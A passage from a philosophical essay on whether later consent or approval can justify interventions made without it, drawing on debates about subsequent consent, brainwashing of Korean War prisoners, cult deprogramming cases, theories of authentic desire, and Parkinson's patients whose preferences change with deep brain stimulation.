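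Carter knew that an intervener could manufacture such consent. Her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), excludes consent that rests on missing information or a logical error, as well as consent that the intervener gains by "warping" the person's preferences. Brainwashing is the obvious example of warping, and Van De Veer refers to a case of it when he discusses her conditions.

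The exclusion is sensible, but it is hard to apply without already knowing which preferences were warped. A psychiatrist may think that psychosis warped the patient's preferences and that medication corrected them. A patient who liked her life before the medication could say that her preferences were sound until the medication warped them.

Van De Veer has a more basic objection. A person has a right not to be interfered with until she gives it up, so if doctors restrain her on Monday and she consents on Friday, she still had the right on Monday. He finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how the later consent could remove it. In a later book he imagines a man who is knocked out by a gang of hoodlums and so misses a plane that explodes. The man is grateful, but the gang still wronged him. In 1994 Tziporah Kasachkoff raised a further difficulty. If a patient is grateful for her treatment but regrets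 it after her values change again, defenders of later consent would have to say which opinion settles whether the doctors acted permissibly, and how many times she may revise that verdict.

### Chwang's defence

Chwang replies that each of these objections is either a problem for ordinary prior consent as well, or no problem at all. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, these objections can't show that subsequent consent never does.

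Chwang begins by distinguishing consent, which only means not minding, from gratitude. This rules out the hoodlums example, because the man is grateful but could still demand compensation. Chwang can consent to eat at your favourite restaurant while wanting to go to his own. A graduate student once cited a draft of his paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind. There is nothing mysterious about not minding something after it has happened.

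This seems right about the attitude, but Van De Veer's puzzle was how a later attitude could affect the earlier act. Chwang's answer comes from his reply to another of Van De Veer's objections, that the patient might be struck by lightning before she could consent. He says we can assess an act by how things actually turn out or by what the agent could reasonably expect. If we go by actual outcomes, bad luck can also undermine prior consent, for instance if someone tampers with the evidence so that a surgeon believes a patient agreed to an operation she had refused. If we go by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who reasonably expected consent from a person who then died. Chwang compares expecting consent in this way to a bank lending money today because of a future repayment.

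Chwang accepts that, on the second way of assessing acts, consent strictly speaking conveys no power at all and the authority comes from justifiably expecting it, as the comparison with a loan implies. The survey data are then directly relevant to whether a particular commitment is permissible, because a doctor would need good grounds for expecting that this patient will later not mind. Most committed patients who had thought they didn't need hospital still thought so a few weeks after leaving, and those who had changed their minds often still felt aggrieved. None of the surveys above asked patients whether they waived their complaint, which is the deciding question on Chwang's account. Some patients who resent the admission might still say that they don't want to pursue a complaint, so the share who waive it could be higher or lower than the approval rates.

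Chwang then discusses Kasachkoff's patient who keeps changing her mind. He says people also vacillate before an intervention, and we can't always go by their most recent answer. Someone might refuse an operation while sober and agree to it drunk just before it starts. Chwang mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, but he doesn't think any rule handles every case. He imagines a creature that has always liked wearing its red hat and then, in five minutes of unusual lucidity, forbids anyone ever to let it wear the hat again. He isn't sure what we should do in that case.

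The hardest objection for Chwang is that a scientist could brainwash people into consenting afterwards. He replies that the scientist could equally brainwash them into consenting beforehand. That consent would be worthless, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless in general. Brainwashed consent is invalid in both cases because brainwashing bypasses the person's rational faculties. He contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's example of an officer who pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge. The officer does not interfere with the man's reasoning, so whether the man later minds still depends on it.

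Psychiatric treatment doesn't fit either example very well. An antipsychotic drug doesn't persuade anyone, so in one sense it bypasses reason. But if the drug only restores a patient's ability to think clearly, and she then decides on reflection that her admission was right, her approval has come through her reason. It is hard to tell her apart from a patient whom the drug has simply made more compliant. Gardner and colleagues' repeated questions help a little, since compliant patients would probably also have become more polite about how the hospital had treated them.

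### Trying the account on child-rearing

Chwang needs his account to permit normal upbringing and rule out cult indoctrination. He borrows Haley Richmond's point that in almost any successful upbringing, parents both restrict a child and teach her the values that later lead her to appreciate the restrictions. Suppose one girl's parents make her do homework every evening and bring her up to admire hard work, while another girl's parents, who belong to a cult, make her pray for the same length of time and bring her up to admire obedience. At thirty, both women are grateful for what they were made to do.

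Neither woman had an earlier opinion that could count for more than her later one, and Chwang doesn't say which causal routes are legitimate. We can't distinguish the two cases by whether the teaching bypassed reason, because small children learn mostly through habit, imitation and praise, both when their parents teach them to share their toys and when they teach them to fear outsiders.

The cult's beliefs may be false and the value of hard work real, but a distinction on that basis depends on what was taught, not on how the teaching led to approval. We would also have to judge the lessons ourselves before we could decide whether the daughter's approval counted.

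It seems more promising to look at what the parents did later. The first girl probably went to school with children from other families and heard some of them say that homework was pointless. She could have come to agree, so in Dworkin's terms her parents made a wager they could lose. If the cult kept its children away from outsiders and punished doubt, the second girl had much less chance of changing her mind, and her parents had fixed the result.

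This gives a plausible ranking of upbringings, with many strict but unexceptional families in the middle, but it can't be the whole answer. Good parents instil some values, such as a horror of cruelty, so firmly that their children never seriously reconsider them, and hardly anyone objects to this. Some people manage to leave cults, and their escape doesn't make the indoctrination acceptable. In practice we judge an upbringing mostly by how the child was treated and what she can do as an adult, and her gratitude adds little.

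### The refusal at the time

Even if Chwang could specify the legitimate routes, his account would have trouble with people who refused at the time and reasoned well throughout. Sun describes a patient who needs surgery to restore the function of his broken nose. The surgeon offers cosmetic work during the same operation, and the patient clearly declines. The surgeon is very good at predicting who will like their results, so he does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

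Chwang could reply that the patient's love of the nose is gladness, not consent. Sun therefore adds a second version, in which the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and his anger fades over several years until he no longer minds. She argues that on Chwang's account the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible. Appealing to reasonable expectations doesn't help Chwang much here, because this surgeon's predictions are reliable. Nobody drugged or manipulated the patient, so the way he stopped minding seems legitimate.

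Chwang has a possible reply, which he develops for a different case. He accepts that a man may not have sex with a woman who refuses, even if he knows that she will consent afterwards, because, he says, refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time when something as intimate as sex is at stake. This rule would naturally extend to surgery and forced injections, which are also intimate, though in a different way. But then subsequent consent could justify bodily interventions only on people who hadn't refused, such as unconscious patients in emergency research, one of the uses Chwang has in mind. It couldn't justify them on the patients Stone's theory is about, who did refuse.

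Tom Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, defends a general rule against overriding a person's refusal because they will later approve. His friend Alfred has long wanted a pierced ear, loses his nerve on the day and will certainly regain it. Dougherty thinks it would be wrong to pierce Alfred's ear today, even knowing that Alfred will say afterwards that it would have been fine. He qualifies the rule in two ways that matter for psychiatry. Other considerations, such as someone's safety, can outweigh a refusal, and the rule covers only "well-formed" refusals, meaning those made in a suitable state of mind.

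The best justification for committing some patients is probably that they are in danger and their refusal may come from the illness. A woman in a severe psychotic episode may meet both conditions on the day she is admitted, so doctors don't need to predict whether she will thank them. If she later agrees that she was ill and in danger, that is some evidence that they judged the situation correctly.

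Dougherty thinks that a surgeon may plausibly continue if a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs him to stop, since pain and fear have disturbed the patient's judgement. Sun thinks that pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent. She discusses a real case, made famous by a viral video, of a woman called Jessica who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a canyon swing if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she repeatedly asked him not to, but he pushed her. Sun argues that he wronged her, even though she had asked for the push in advance and was glad afterwards, because she had withdrawn her consent before he pushed her.

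Sun's reason is that consent protects both autonomy, a person's ability to act on the desires she endorses when she is calm, and bodily integrity, which concerns how she experiences her own body at a particular moment. Sun applies this to a woman who asks her family to get her into hospital, by force if necessary, if she ever becomes suicidal. The woman then has a breakdown and begs them not to commit her. Sun thinks they should do it anyway, and that doing so respects her autonomy. But Sun also thinks the awful feeling they are left with is something like guilt, and that it is a response to a real moral infraction.

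This fits the patients' answers better than the "thank you" theory does. A former patient who says that she needed hospital, and that she still resents how she got there, may be right about both. On Sun's view, her resentment could be an accurate judgement about what clinicians did to her, though clinicians who hope for her thanks might treat it as a sign that she hasn't fully recovered.

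## Brainwashing, religious conversion and deprogramming

In disputes about brainwashing, people often explain away disagreement without having diagnosed an illness, unlike a clinician who treats a former patient's resentment as a symptom. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal describes the testimony of a man who had left the Unification Church, the religious movement led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. He said he would not freely have chosen to leave earlier, because the group had taught him to blame any doubts on his own inability to do what was right. A psychiatrist testified that five current members showed the effects of coercion, and he listed their childlike smiles among the symptoms. The church and the psychiatrist could each discount members' feelings that counted against their view.

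The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1951, from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind. Researchers often prefer "coercive persuasion", which means changing the beliefs of someone who cannot leave.

### Prisoners in Korea and China

When the Korean War ended in 1953, the two sides agreed not to send any prisoner home against his will. Twenty-three Americans and one Briton chose to stay with the communists. They had 90 days to reconsider, and two of the Americans changed their minds. The US Army court-martialled and imprisoned both, which gave the others a reason to keep quiet about any doubts.

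Most of the remaining 21 Americans eventually went home. Aaron Wilson, who had little schooling and had spent three years in captivity, returned in 1956 and later flew an American flag in his front yard. James Veneris worked in a Chinese steel mill, became a committed communist and stayed for life. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he had refused to go home because of racial discrimination. He had taken his captors' classes in communist theory, but the discrimination was real even if they had drawn his attention to it.

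More than 14,000 prisoners held by the other side also refused to go home, and many of them had fought against the communists in the Chinese Civil War. Anyone who takes the 21 refusals as proof of brainwashing needs a reason other than the refusals themselves to treat the 14,000 differently.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning American prisoners for the army. He reports in *Brainwashing* (1960) that hardly any prisoners of war had converted to communism. Many had made propaganda broadcasts or signed petitions, but mostly to survive.

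The more difficult cases were Western civilians in Chinese prisons, some of whom came out insisting that they were guilty. Schein thinks perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full programme, which he divides into two phases. In the first, "unfreezing", poor food, broken sleep and sometimes manacles wore the prisoner down. Guards cut him off from outside news, and he shared a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their reform and attacked him day and night whenever he claimed innocence. In the second phase he began to see that his cellmates sincerely wanted to reform, came to identify with one or more of them, and started judging his past as they did. An innocent letter about a trip through farmland now looked to him like economic intelligence for the enemy. His cellmates became his friends once he confessed sincerely.

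Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, quote a former prisoner who said on release, "We are grateful for such light sentences." They interviewed only 15 people, three to five years after the experience, and chose them because each had either given in to the full programme or successfully resisted it.

One prisoner felt no guilt for his first two years in prison. Then, in a personal crisis, he remembered leaving a friend's house one morning and finding a man dead of starvation on the doorstep, and realised that he had mostly been annoyed that his day was spoiled. He concluded that he was selfish and that he had been a spy. The researchers found no evidence that any of these prisoners had spied, but he was probably right about his callousness. The prison led him to both conclusions in the same way, and the true one must have made the false one easier to believe. An outsider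 who heard him talk thoughtfully about the dead man might have believed the rest of his confession too.

Schein followed the Americans who seemed to be converts when they reached Hong Kong. Several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Several others wavered between the two sides, and some kept their new principles and remained grateful to the Chinese. He calls lasting conversion "a rare outcome" that required both a predisposition in the prisoner and an unusually effective prison. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who interviewed Westerners expelled from China and Chinese who had fled, also found few lasting converts among the Westerners.

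Many prisoners who held the new beliefs in a Chinese cell gave them up at home, which is good evidence that prison pressure was sustaining many of the conversions. But they were returning to a country hostile to communism, so they faced pressure there too. Schein thought that a change lasted only if it fitted a person's other values and people at home supported it. Social pressure explains the many who recanted more easily than the few who stayed grateful despite that hostility.

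### Patricia Hearst's two stories

In February 1974 a small revolutionary group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped Patricia Hearst, a 19-year-old newspaper heiress. Two months later she announced in a recorded message that she had chosen to stay and fight alongside her kidnappers, and then helped them rob a bank in San Francisco. At her trial in 1976 she said she had acted out of fear.

In *United States v. Hearst* (1976), Hearst's lawyers wanted psychiatrists to testify about how captivity had affected her. The federal district court denied the government's request to exclude that testimony, but it did exclude evidence from the psychologist Margaret Singer on psycholinguistics, the study of how language reflects a person's mind. The jury convicted Hearst.

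The defence faced two explanations that are hard to reconcile. If Hearst robbed the bank because she was afraid her kidnappers would kill her, her values had not changed, and the recorded message was a lie told under threat. If they had converted her, she meant what she said and took part willingly. The law has long recognised duress as an excuse. Under the second explanation, a jury would have to excuse someone who wanted to commit a crime, on the grounds of how she came to want it.

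Her later disapproval of the robbery couldn't settle the matter either. By the time of the trial she was away from the group and facing prison, so she had a strong reason to disown the robbery even if she had once believed in it. She had expressed her approval while living among her kidnappers, when it would also have been unsafe to say the opposite.

### Five adult converts and their parents

In the same decade, some parents tried to undo their adult children's religious conversions by having them deprogrammed. A deprogrammer, often a former member, argues with the convert until she renounces the group, and in many cases the family keeps her from leaving. In *Katz*, the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church asked a court to make them temporary conservators, or legal guardians, for 30 days so that they could have their children deprogrammed.

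The hearing lasted more than two weeks. One father said that his 25-year-old daughter, Barbara Underwood, had lost her wide interests during four years in the church and had become childlike and artificially cheerful. He thought she had a mind of her own but that something controlled it, as in hypnosis. The parents' psychiatrist had interviewed each convert for about an hour and a quarter. A psychologist who had studied prisoners from the Korean War said that the converts' drawings resembled the prisoners'. She admitted that her findings didn't match any category in the standard diagnostic manual.

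The converts' own psychologist tested them and found none of the signs he would have expected in prisoners of war. Their psychiatrist called coercive persuasion speculative without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or comparable fear. All five converts denied that anyone had coerced them, and one, Leslie Brown, had left the group and come back after four days of reflection. But their evidence also showed that recruiters had worked under another organisation's name and mentioned Moon's church only after a newcomer had spent some time with them.

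The trial judge sided with the parents. He said he could see a parent's love for a child and didn't need to look beyond that. Four days later the California Court of Appeal restricted the parents' powers and told them not to use anyone to alter their children's beliefs. Nonetheless, about a week after the trial judge's order, Underwood dismissed her lawyers and agreed to the conservatorship. Her lawyers told the court they couldn't establish whether she had done so freely. Within another two weeks Brown and Jacqueline Katz had signed similar papers.

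If the church had controlled Underwood's mind, a week with her parents might have freed it, though it would be odd for such thorough control to give way so quickly. A sceptic could equally say that her parents were the ones who coerced her, or that she was tired of fighting her family. Brown's history is even less conclusive, because she had chosen the church after four days away from it and then chose her parents after less than three weeks in their custody.

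The appeal court ruled for the two converts who had not given in. The old law allowed conservators for people likely to be deceived by "artful and designing persons", and the judges thought this wording was too vague to apply to ideas, because advertising constantly exposes everyone to such people. They also said that a court could not decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone without judging the faith itself. The state could not force treatment on a person unless she was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for her own food, clothing or shelter. In a footnote, the judges compared the theft of a person's beliefs to the theft of her good name, and said that either "coercive persuasion" or summary legal action could take away her beliefs.

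The judges accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the experts' theory, and that the testimony would have supported the trial judge if he believed it. They did not decide that the converts were right about their own minds.

### What the experts could establish

In the mid-1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed Singer, by then the best-known expert witness on brainwashing by cults, to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. Before the task force reported, the APA joined a legal brief arguing that her theory was not a meaningful scientific concept, but it soon withdrew its name to wait for the report. The APA then rejected the report for lacking scientific merit and criticised the methods of the studies behind it.

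According to the ruling in *United States v. Fishman* (N.D. Cal. 1990), Steven Fishman pleaded insanity to mail fraud charges and wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The judge excluded their testimony on thought reform because the relevant experts did not generally accept the theory, and general acceptance was then the legal test for scientific evidence. The American Sociological Association had joined a brief against the theory and later withdrawn, but the judge found no sign that its position had changed. Lifton, whose work on Chinese prisons the theory drew on, had himself written that cults were not mainly a psychiatric problem.

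The ruling doesn't show that the theory was false. Fishman had to prove that experts accepted it, and many reputable psychologists and sociologists had supplied statements on each side. The judge also explained why the question is difficult. Researchers can't observe free will, so they can only infer coercion from how many people do the same thing in the same situation. We are confident that a mugger with a knife is coercing people because most of them hand over their money, whereas only some give to a harmless beggar.

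Other courts looked at how the group had recruited or held its members. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled six to one that two former members could sue the Unification Church for fraud (Los Angeles Times, *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*). They said recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used subtle techniques to convert them. The following year, in a case against the Hare Krishna movement, appeal judges rejected a brainwashing claim that required proof of physical restraint (Los Angeles Times, *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*). A court can investigate whether a recruiter lied about his church or physically restrained a convert without first deciding whether her present beliefs are really hers.

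### Most guests went home

One way to test the judge's comparison is to count how many of the church's guests joined. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a study of 21-day workshop programmes that introduced people to the Unification Church, 71% of the guests dropped out after the first two days. Only 9% of all guests eventually joined, about a third of those who stayed past the first two days. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later.

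The best-known figures on how many workshop guests joined the Unification Church and stayed come from Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics. According to the survey catalogue BRIN, her survey covered British members of the church and people who attended or applied to attend its workshops in the London area. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she reported that about nine in ten workshop guests did not join, and that most who did left within a couple of years.

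These figures make it very hard to believe that the workshops were irresistible, but a technique can be manipulative without working on most people. An investment scheme built on lies is still a fraud if it fools only one listener in ten, and the people it fools are likely to be those with the fewest friends to warn them. The finding about outside ties fits this kind of manipulation, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that lonely people value a close community more.

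Workshops may also have differed between London and California. Many critics of the church were thinking of its camp at Boonville in California, where recruitment was more systematic and relatively effective. Some English members reportedly thought their American counterparts were fanatics. The London count is therefore weak evidence about Boonville.

High turnover makes members' approval more informative than that of Paul's vampires, none of whom regrets becoming a vampire. If living in the church made everyone approve of living there, few people would leave. When a member stays for ten years while most of her friends leave, their leaving shows that she could have decided otherwise, at least if she was as free to go as they were.

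Someone visiting the church wouldn't see this, however. Suppose that 100 guests attend workshops, nine join and five of those nine later leave. The visitor meets the four remaining members, who are all happy and say that joining was the best decision of their lives. The visitor can learn almost nothing from their agreement, because anyone who disagreed would no longer be there. The visitor should also talk to the five who left.

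### Former members are not neutral either

Some people leave a religious group because a deprogrammer persuades them to, and he also teaches them what to think about their time in it. This may make them less reliable witnesses, even though they have seen the group from both inside and outside. *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, an article in the journal *American Behavioral Scientist*, describes how deprogrammed members learn to reinterpret their time in the group in explicitly negative terms. Deprogrammed members are also especially likely to become activists against such groups. In *Katz*, one former member who testified for the parents was running a rehabilitation centre in Arizona that deprogrammed others.

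Converts tend to say that the church rescued them from an empty life, and deprogrammed people tend to say that deprogramming rescued them from the church. Each group's account gives it good reason to discount the other's. One former member who became a therapist recalled that the church had encouraged him to exaggerate his earlier sins. Some of his clients had misled researchers while they were still members by exaggerating the problems they had before joining and playing down their difficulties inside. A brainwashing account can also be convenient because, as Richardson argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, it absolves almost everyone except the group, including the person who joined and the family who may have resorted to force.

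Sociologists tested whether the way people left a religious movement predicted what they said about it afterwards. In 1981 Trudy Solomon published a survey of about 100 former members of the Unification Church. Those who had gone through deprogramming or had been in contact with the anti-cult movement were more likely to say that the church had brainwashed them. In 1984 Stuart Wright published interviews with 45 people who had voluntarily left controversial religious movements. About two thirds felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten said that the group had duped or brainwashed them.

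Lewis (1986) writes in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* that the main evidence for the popular image of cults had come from deprogrammed former members. He compared the attitudes of people who had left in different ways. His later *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* sums up this research and reports a high correlation between negative, stereotyped attitudes and exposure to anti-cult influence after leaving. In his later, more limited data on two other groups, former members were generally positive.

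Deprogramming may be the cause, but the correlation could have other explanations. Parents probably hired deprogrammers for the children who had changed most alarmingly, and some of those children may have had the worst experiences. People who left on their own may have had milder experiences or been less committed, which would also have made their memories kinder. Someone who already hated the church would be more likely to seek out its opponents afterwards. People who found leaving painful may prefer to believe that it taught them something, so "wiser for the experience" is not quite neutral either.

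Samples that consist mostly of deprogrammed people can give a badly misleading picture of everyone who left such groups. In two surveys from 1979 and 1982, covering 49 former members, 31 had left through forced or court-backed deprogramming, 12 through some form of persuasion, and only six voluntarily. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of those who leave through forced deprogramming say the group brainwashed them, compared with 10% of those who leave voluntarily. Among the 37 people who left in one of these two ways, about 69% would say so. But if 90% of all leavers leave voluntarily and the rest through forced deprogramming, the overall figure would be only 17%.

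Deprogrammers benefit from the same kind of selection as the church. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* reports interviews with 50 current and former members who had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, including some who had gone back to their group after it. Anyone who asks only former members about deprogramming misses these people, just as a visitor to the church misses those who left. A fair investigator would talk to both those who went back and those who left after deprogramming, because they have all been through conversion and deprogramming but reached opposite conclusions.

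Public opinion also adds pressure. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, describes a survey that asked a thousand middle-aged Americans about various named people. A higher percentage said they did not admire Moon than said so of anyone else except Charles Manson, who had ordered a series of murders. A former member who told her neighbours that she had quite enjoyed the church risked a good deal of suspicion.

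The later approval of converts and of deprogrammed people is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reasons. But people may have treated the two groups differently, and investigators can check this without asking whether anyone now approves. They can find out who lied about the church's name, who slept four hours a night, who handed over her earnings and who was locked in a room. One former member in *Katz* said that fund-raising teams worked from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., six days a week. Deprogrammers who kept an adult locked in a room until she changed her mind used a method that recruiters at ordinary workshops generally did not. If recruiters lied to her about who they were, that is a separate complaint and doesn't justify confining her.

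### Whose desires are they?

Philosophers have a version of this dispute that leaves out the disagreements over evidence. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it relates to their other desires. If an addict takes a drug while wishing that his desire for it would not move him to act, the desire overpowers him, and taking the drug is in an important sense not what he wants. If he is glad to have the desire and would keep it if he could, he has made it his own. On this view, a convert who wants to pray all day and approves of wanting it is acting on her own desire when she prays. If she wants to avoid the church after deprogramming and approves of that desire, it is also her own.

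Frankfurt's view explains why we pity the unwilling addict, but a thorough enough manipulator could implant the approval along with the desire. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has come to love hard work by thinking about her life and choosing it over the years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, and the dean wants her to publish more. He hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. When Beth wakes up, she wants to work all day, and on reflection she fully endorses that desire. If Frankfurt is right, Beth's desire to work seems as much her own as Ann's is.

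Mele thinks this is wrong. Beth's new values bypassed her ability to assess and control her own attitudes, and she can't now get rid of them. So two people can want and endorse all the same things today, while only one of them is autonomous with respect to those values. Mele's condition is historical, and it resembles Chwang's reply that mind control bypasses reason. It works well for an overnight change, but the Chinese prisoner changed over months and reasoned throughout. His cellmates convinced him by appealing to his own belief that people should be unselfish.

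John Christman's version of the condition, from the early 1990s, works better for gradual changes. He asks whether the person resisted a desire's development while paying attention to how it was developing, or would have resisted if she had paid attention. Her failure to resist doesn't count if something prevented her from reflecting, or if she was deceiving herself or reasoning badly.

The prisoners in Peking fail Christman's test, since they resisted for as long as they could, and exhaustion and isolation had impaired their reflection. Anyone whom deprogrammers held and harangued against her will also fails it, at least for her first change of heart. A guest at a church workshop is harder to classify. If she would have left on hearing Moon's name, she would have resisted the process had she understood it. But by the time the recruiters told her, she might have made friends and begun to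 share their beliefs, and so no longer minded. Christman needs to decide whether to consider her attitude when she arrived on Friday or when she learned the truth a week later. If her attitude on arrival counts, anyone who comes round to something she first opposed fails the test, and a child who hated her reading lessons might not own her love of books. But if her later attitude counts, recruiters can help her pass the test by not telling her the truth until she no longer minds.

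A reasonable answer is that the child resisted the lessons but not the growing pleasure in reading, whereas the guest relied on false information from the start. This answer depends on how each desire grew, which the person may misremember, especially if the process also taught her a new story about where the desire came from.

Frankfurt was not persuaded that a desire's history matters to whether it is a person's own. He accepted that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, but thought she would then be responsible for what she did with it. He pointed out that circumstances outside our control shape all of us, so if the origin of our desires disqualified them, hardly anyone would have desires of her own. In his view, a desire is a person's own because she now stands behind it, whether it came from a brainwasher, a strict father or an accident of birth.

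Defenders of a historical condition can answer that some influences, like the homework family's but not the cult's, leave a person able to reject what she was taught. But Frankfurt's argument has force for people like Beth years after they were brainwashed. If she writes a brilliant book, it seems strange to give the dean the credit, and if she neglects a sick friend to finish it, she can't simply blame the brainwashers.

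Frankfurt could still say that the dean wronged Beth, because her values can be her own even if the dean had no right to give them to her. If Frankfurt is right that her approval is entirely her own, that still doesn't make it better evidence that the change was good for her. The dean chose hard work because it suited his department. If he had given her a passion for gambling instead, she would have approved of that just as thoroughly.

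## A Parkinson's patient whose judgement changed with a brain stimulator

Beth cannot get rid of the values that the brainwashers gave her, so nobody can ask her opinion when she is free of them. A group of Dutch doctors had a patient whose judgement changed with the settings of his brain stimulator, so they could undo the change and then ask him what he thought of it.

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away a person's control over movement. When drugs no longer help enough, some patients have deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest, which delivers a steady electric current. Doctors can change the current or switch it off.

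*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle, Temel and colleagues, 2004) reports that a 62-year-old man became manic because of electrical stimulation of his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes three years earlier. He behaved chaotically, had grand ideas about himself, ran up serious debts and lost the ability to make competent decisions. He was treated in hospital with a mood-stabilising drug, which didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so much worse that he couldn't leave his bed.

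For a time a compromise had been possible, but the room for it shrank as the disease progressed, according to *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), a later article on the ethics of the treatment. Low settings did too little for his movement, and higher ones left him disinhibited. In the end no setting left him both clear-headed and physically able to function.

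With the stimulator off, he could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled. With it on, he could live on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move reasonably well and manage daily tasks. After an ethical evaluation, his doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulator was off, so they relied on what he said then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and the authorities legally committed him to the regional psychiatric hospital.

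Commitment normally keeps people in hospital against their will. This man agreed to it while he was competent, knowing he would then lose that competence. His case differs from Sun's example of a woman who asks her family to commit her if she becomes suicidal, so that her clear-headed wishes prevail over her illness. He chose the illness while clear-headed, because it came with the ability to move. The philosopher Walter Glannon, quoted by Richter (2026) in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this paradoxical because an autonomous decision to accept a treatment would take away the man's capacity to make later ones.

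### Asking in both states

The patient's choice is better evidence than the vampires' enthusiasm because he had lived both ways and approved of stimulation when it wasn't making him manic. If he had approved only while manic, his doctors would have learned very little from it.

With a reversible change, a doctor can ask a patient in both states which one he prefers.

| Preference with the device off | Preference with the device on | What the answers suggest |
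|---|---|---|
| On | On | The current probably isn't producing the preference |
| Off | On | He prefers whichever state he is in, so the current may be producing the approval |
| On | Off | He may be feeling only the drawbacks of his present state |
| Off | Off | He has little reason to continue |

The Dutch patient's only competent answer is in the first column, because he wasn't competent when stimulated. But stimulation can change what patients choose without making them incompetent. Meier and D'Sa (2025) argue in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that clinicians should offer to ask such patients twice.

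Ruth is a hypothetical patient with Parkinson's disease, a stimulator and a new diagnosis of bowel cancer. Surgeons can either make her more comfortable or attempt a harder operation to remove the cancer. She is competent whether the device is on or off, but when it is on, her mood is low and she refuses the harder operation. When it is off, she feels more confident and is willing to have it.

Meier and D'Sa consider several ways to choose between Ruth's answers. Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, because she will probably live with the result in that state, although her settings may change. They could follow her latest answer, as doctors ordinarily do, but then the outcome may depend on which consultation came last. They could follow her earliest answer, but she will have had the least time to think about it. They could also redesign the treatments until she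 makes the same choice in both states, but this might leave her with hardly any choice.

The most informative option is to write down Ruth's reasons with the device on and with it off, then show her each set in the other state. If she reads, with the device off, that she had thought she couldn't endure the recovery, she can say whether that still seems true. But patients often can't separate the effect of the current from their own reasoning, because the two combine into one coherent story. She also has to read the notes in one of the two states. Meier and D'Sa conclude that if she still gives different answers after reading them in both, she has no neutral viewpoint from which to settle the matter.

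They see no need to investigate further if the patient gives the same answer with the device on and off. That is reasonable in a busy hospital, but something other than the current could distort both answers. A patient worn out by years of illness might refuse an operation both times, and her doctors would be wrong to conclude that nothing was affecting her judgement.

Switching the stimulator off also doesn't fully restore the brain. The effects of the current can take up to a few hours to wear off, and the electrodes leave scars. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, discusses critics who doubt that the treatment is reversible, because some of its effects may not depend on continued stimulation. In a blog post about the paper, *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, he concludes that it is still reversible in a morally important sense when compared with surgery that permanently destroys brain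 tissue, such as a lobotomy. Meier and D'Sa warn that even the reversible effects of stimulation might become permanent after long use. If so, asking the patient with the device off would gradually become a worse test.

### Why trust him with the device off?

The patient chose with the device off, which might be a reason to trust his decision because that state came first. But by then he had lived through three years of stimulation, mania and debt, and his disease had advanced, so the bedridden man who chose was in some respects a new person. He was closer to the unaltered counterpart, though that man would have had no memory of being manic. The patient's memory was useful because it gave him some knowledge of the life he was choosing.

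His competence is a better reason, and his doctors relied on it. Meier and D'Sa explain that in England and Wales, a competent patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A patient who can do this is entitled to make his own choice, even a bad one. If he can do it in only one state, that is a good reason to ask him then. But we can't use competence to choose between Ruth's two answers, because she passes the test both times.

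Having the device off is not in itself a good reason to trust a patient's judgement. Margaret, another of Meier and D'Sa's invented patients, has epilepsy, and when her stimulator is off, seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information. Her doctors should ask her with the device on. The same may be true of some people with severe depression. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, discuss how stimulation might restore such patients' freedom of will. A Parkinson's patient with the stimulator off still has the disease, and usually still takes drugs that can affect mood and behaviour.

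Some philosophers look for a person's authentic preferences, the ones that are really hers, without assuming that a preference is inauthentic because the device produced it. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) judge authenticity by a person's values over time, and distinguish the authenticity of her values from that of her traits. On this approach, a cautious man whose stimulator made him more sociable might find that sociability suited values he had long held, while reckless spending did not. This is a sensible way to examine a gradual change, but it is less useful if the stimulation also changes which of his old values he thinks were important.

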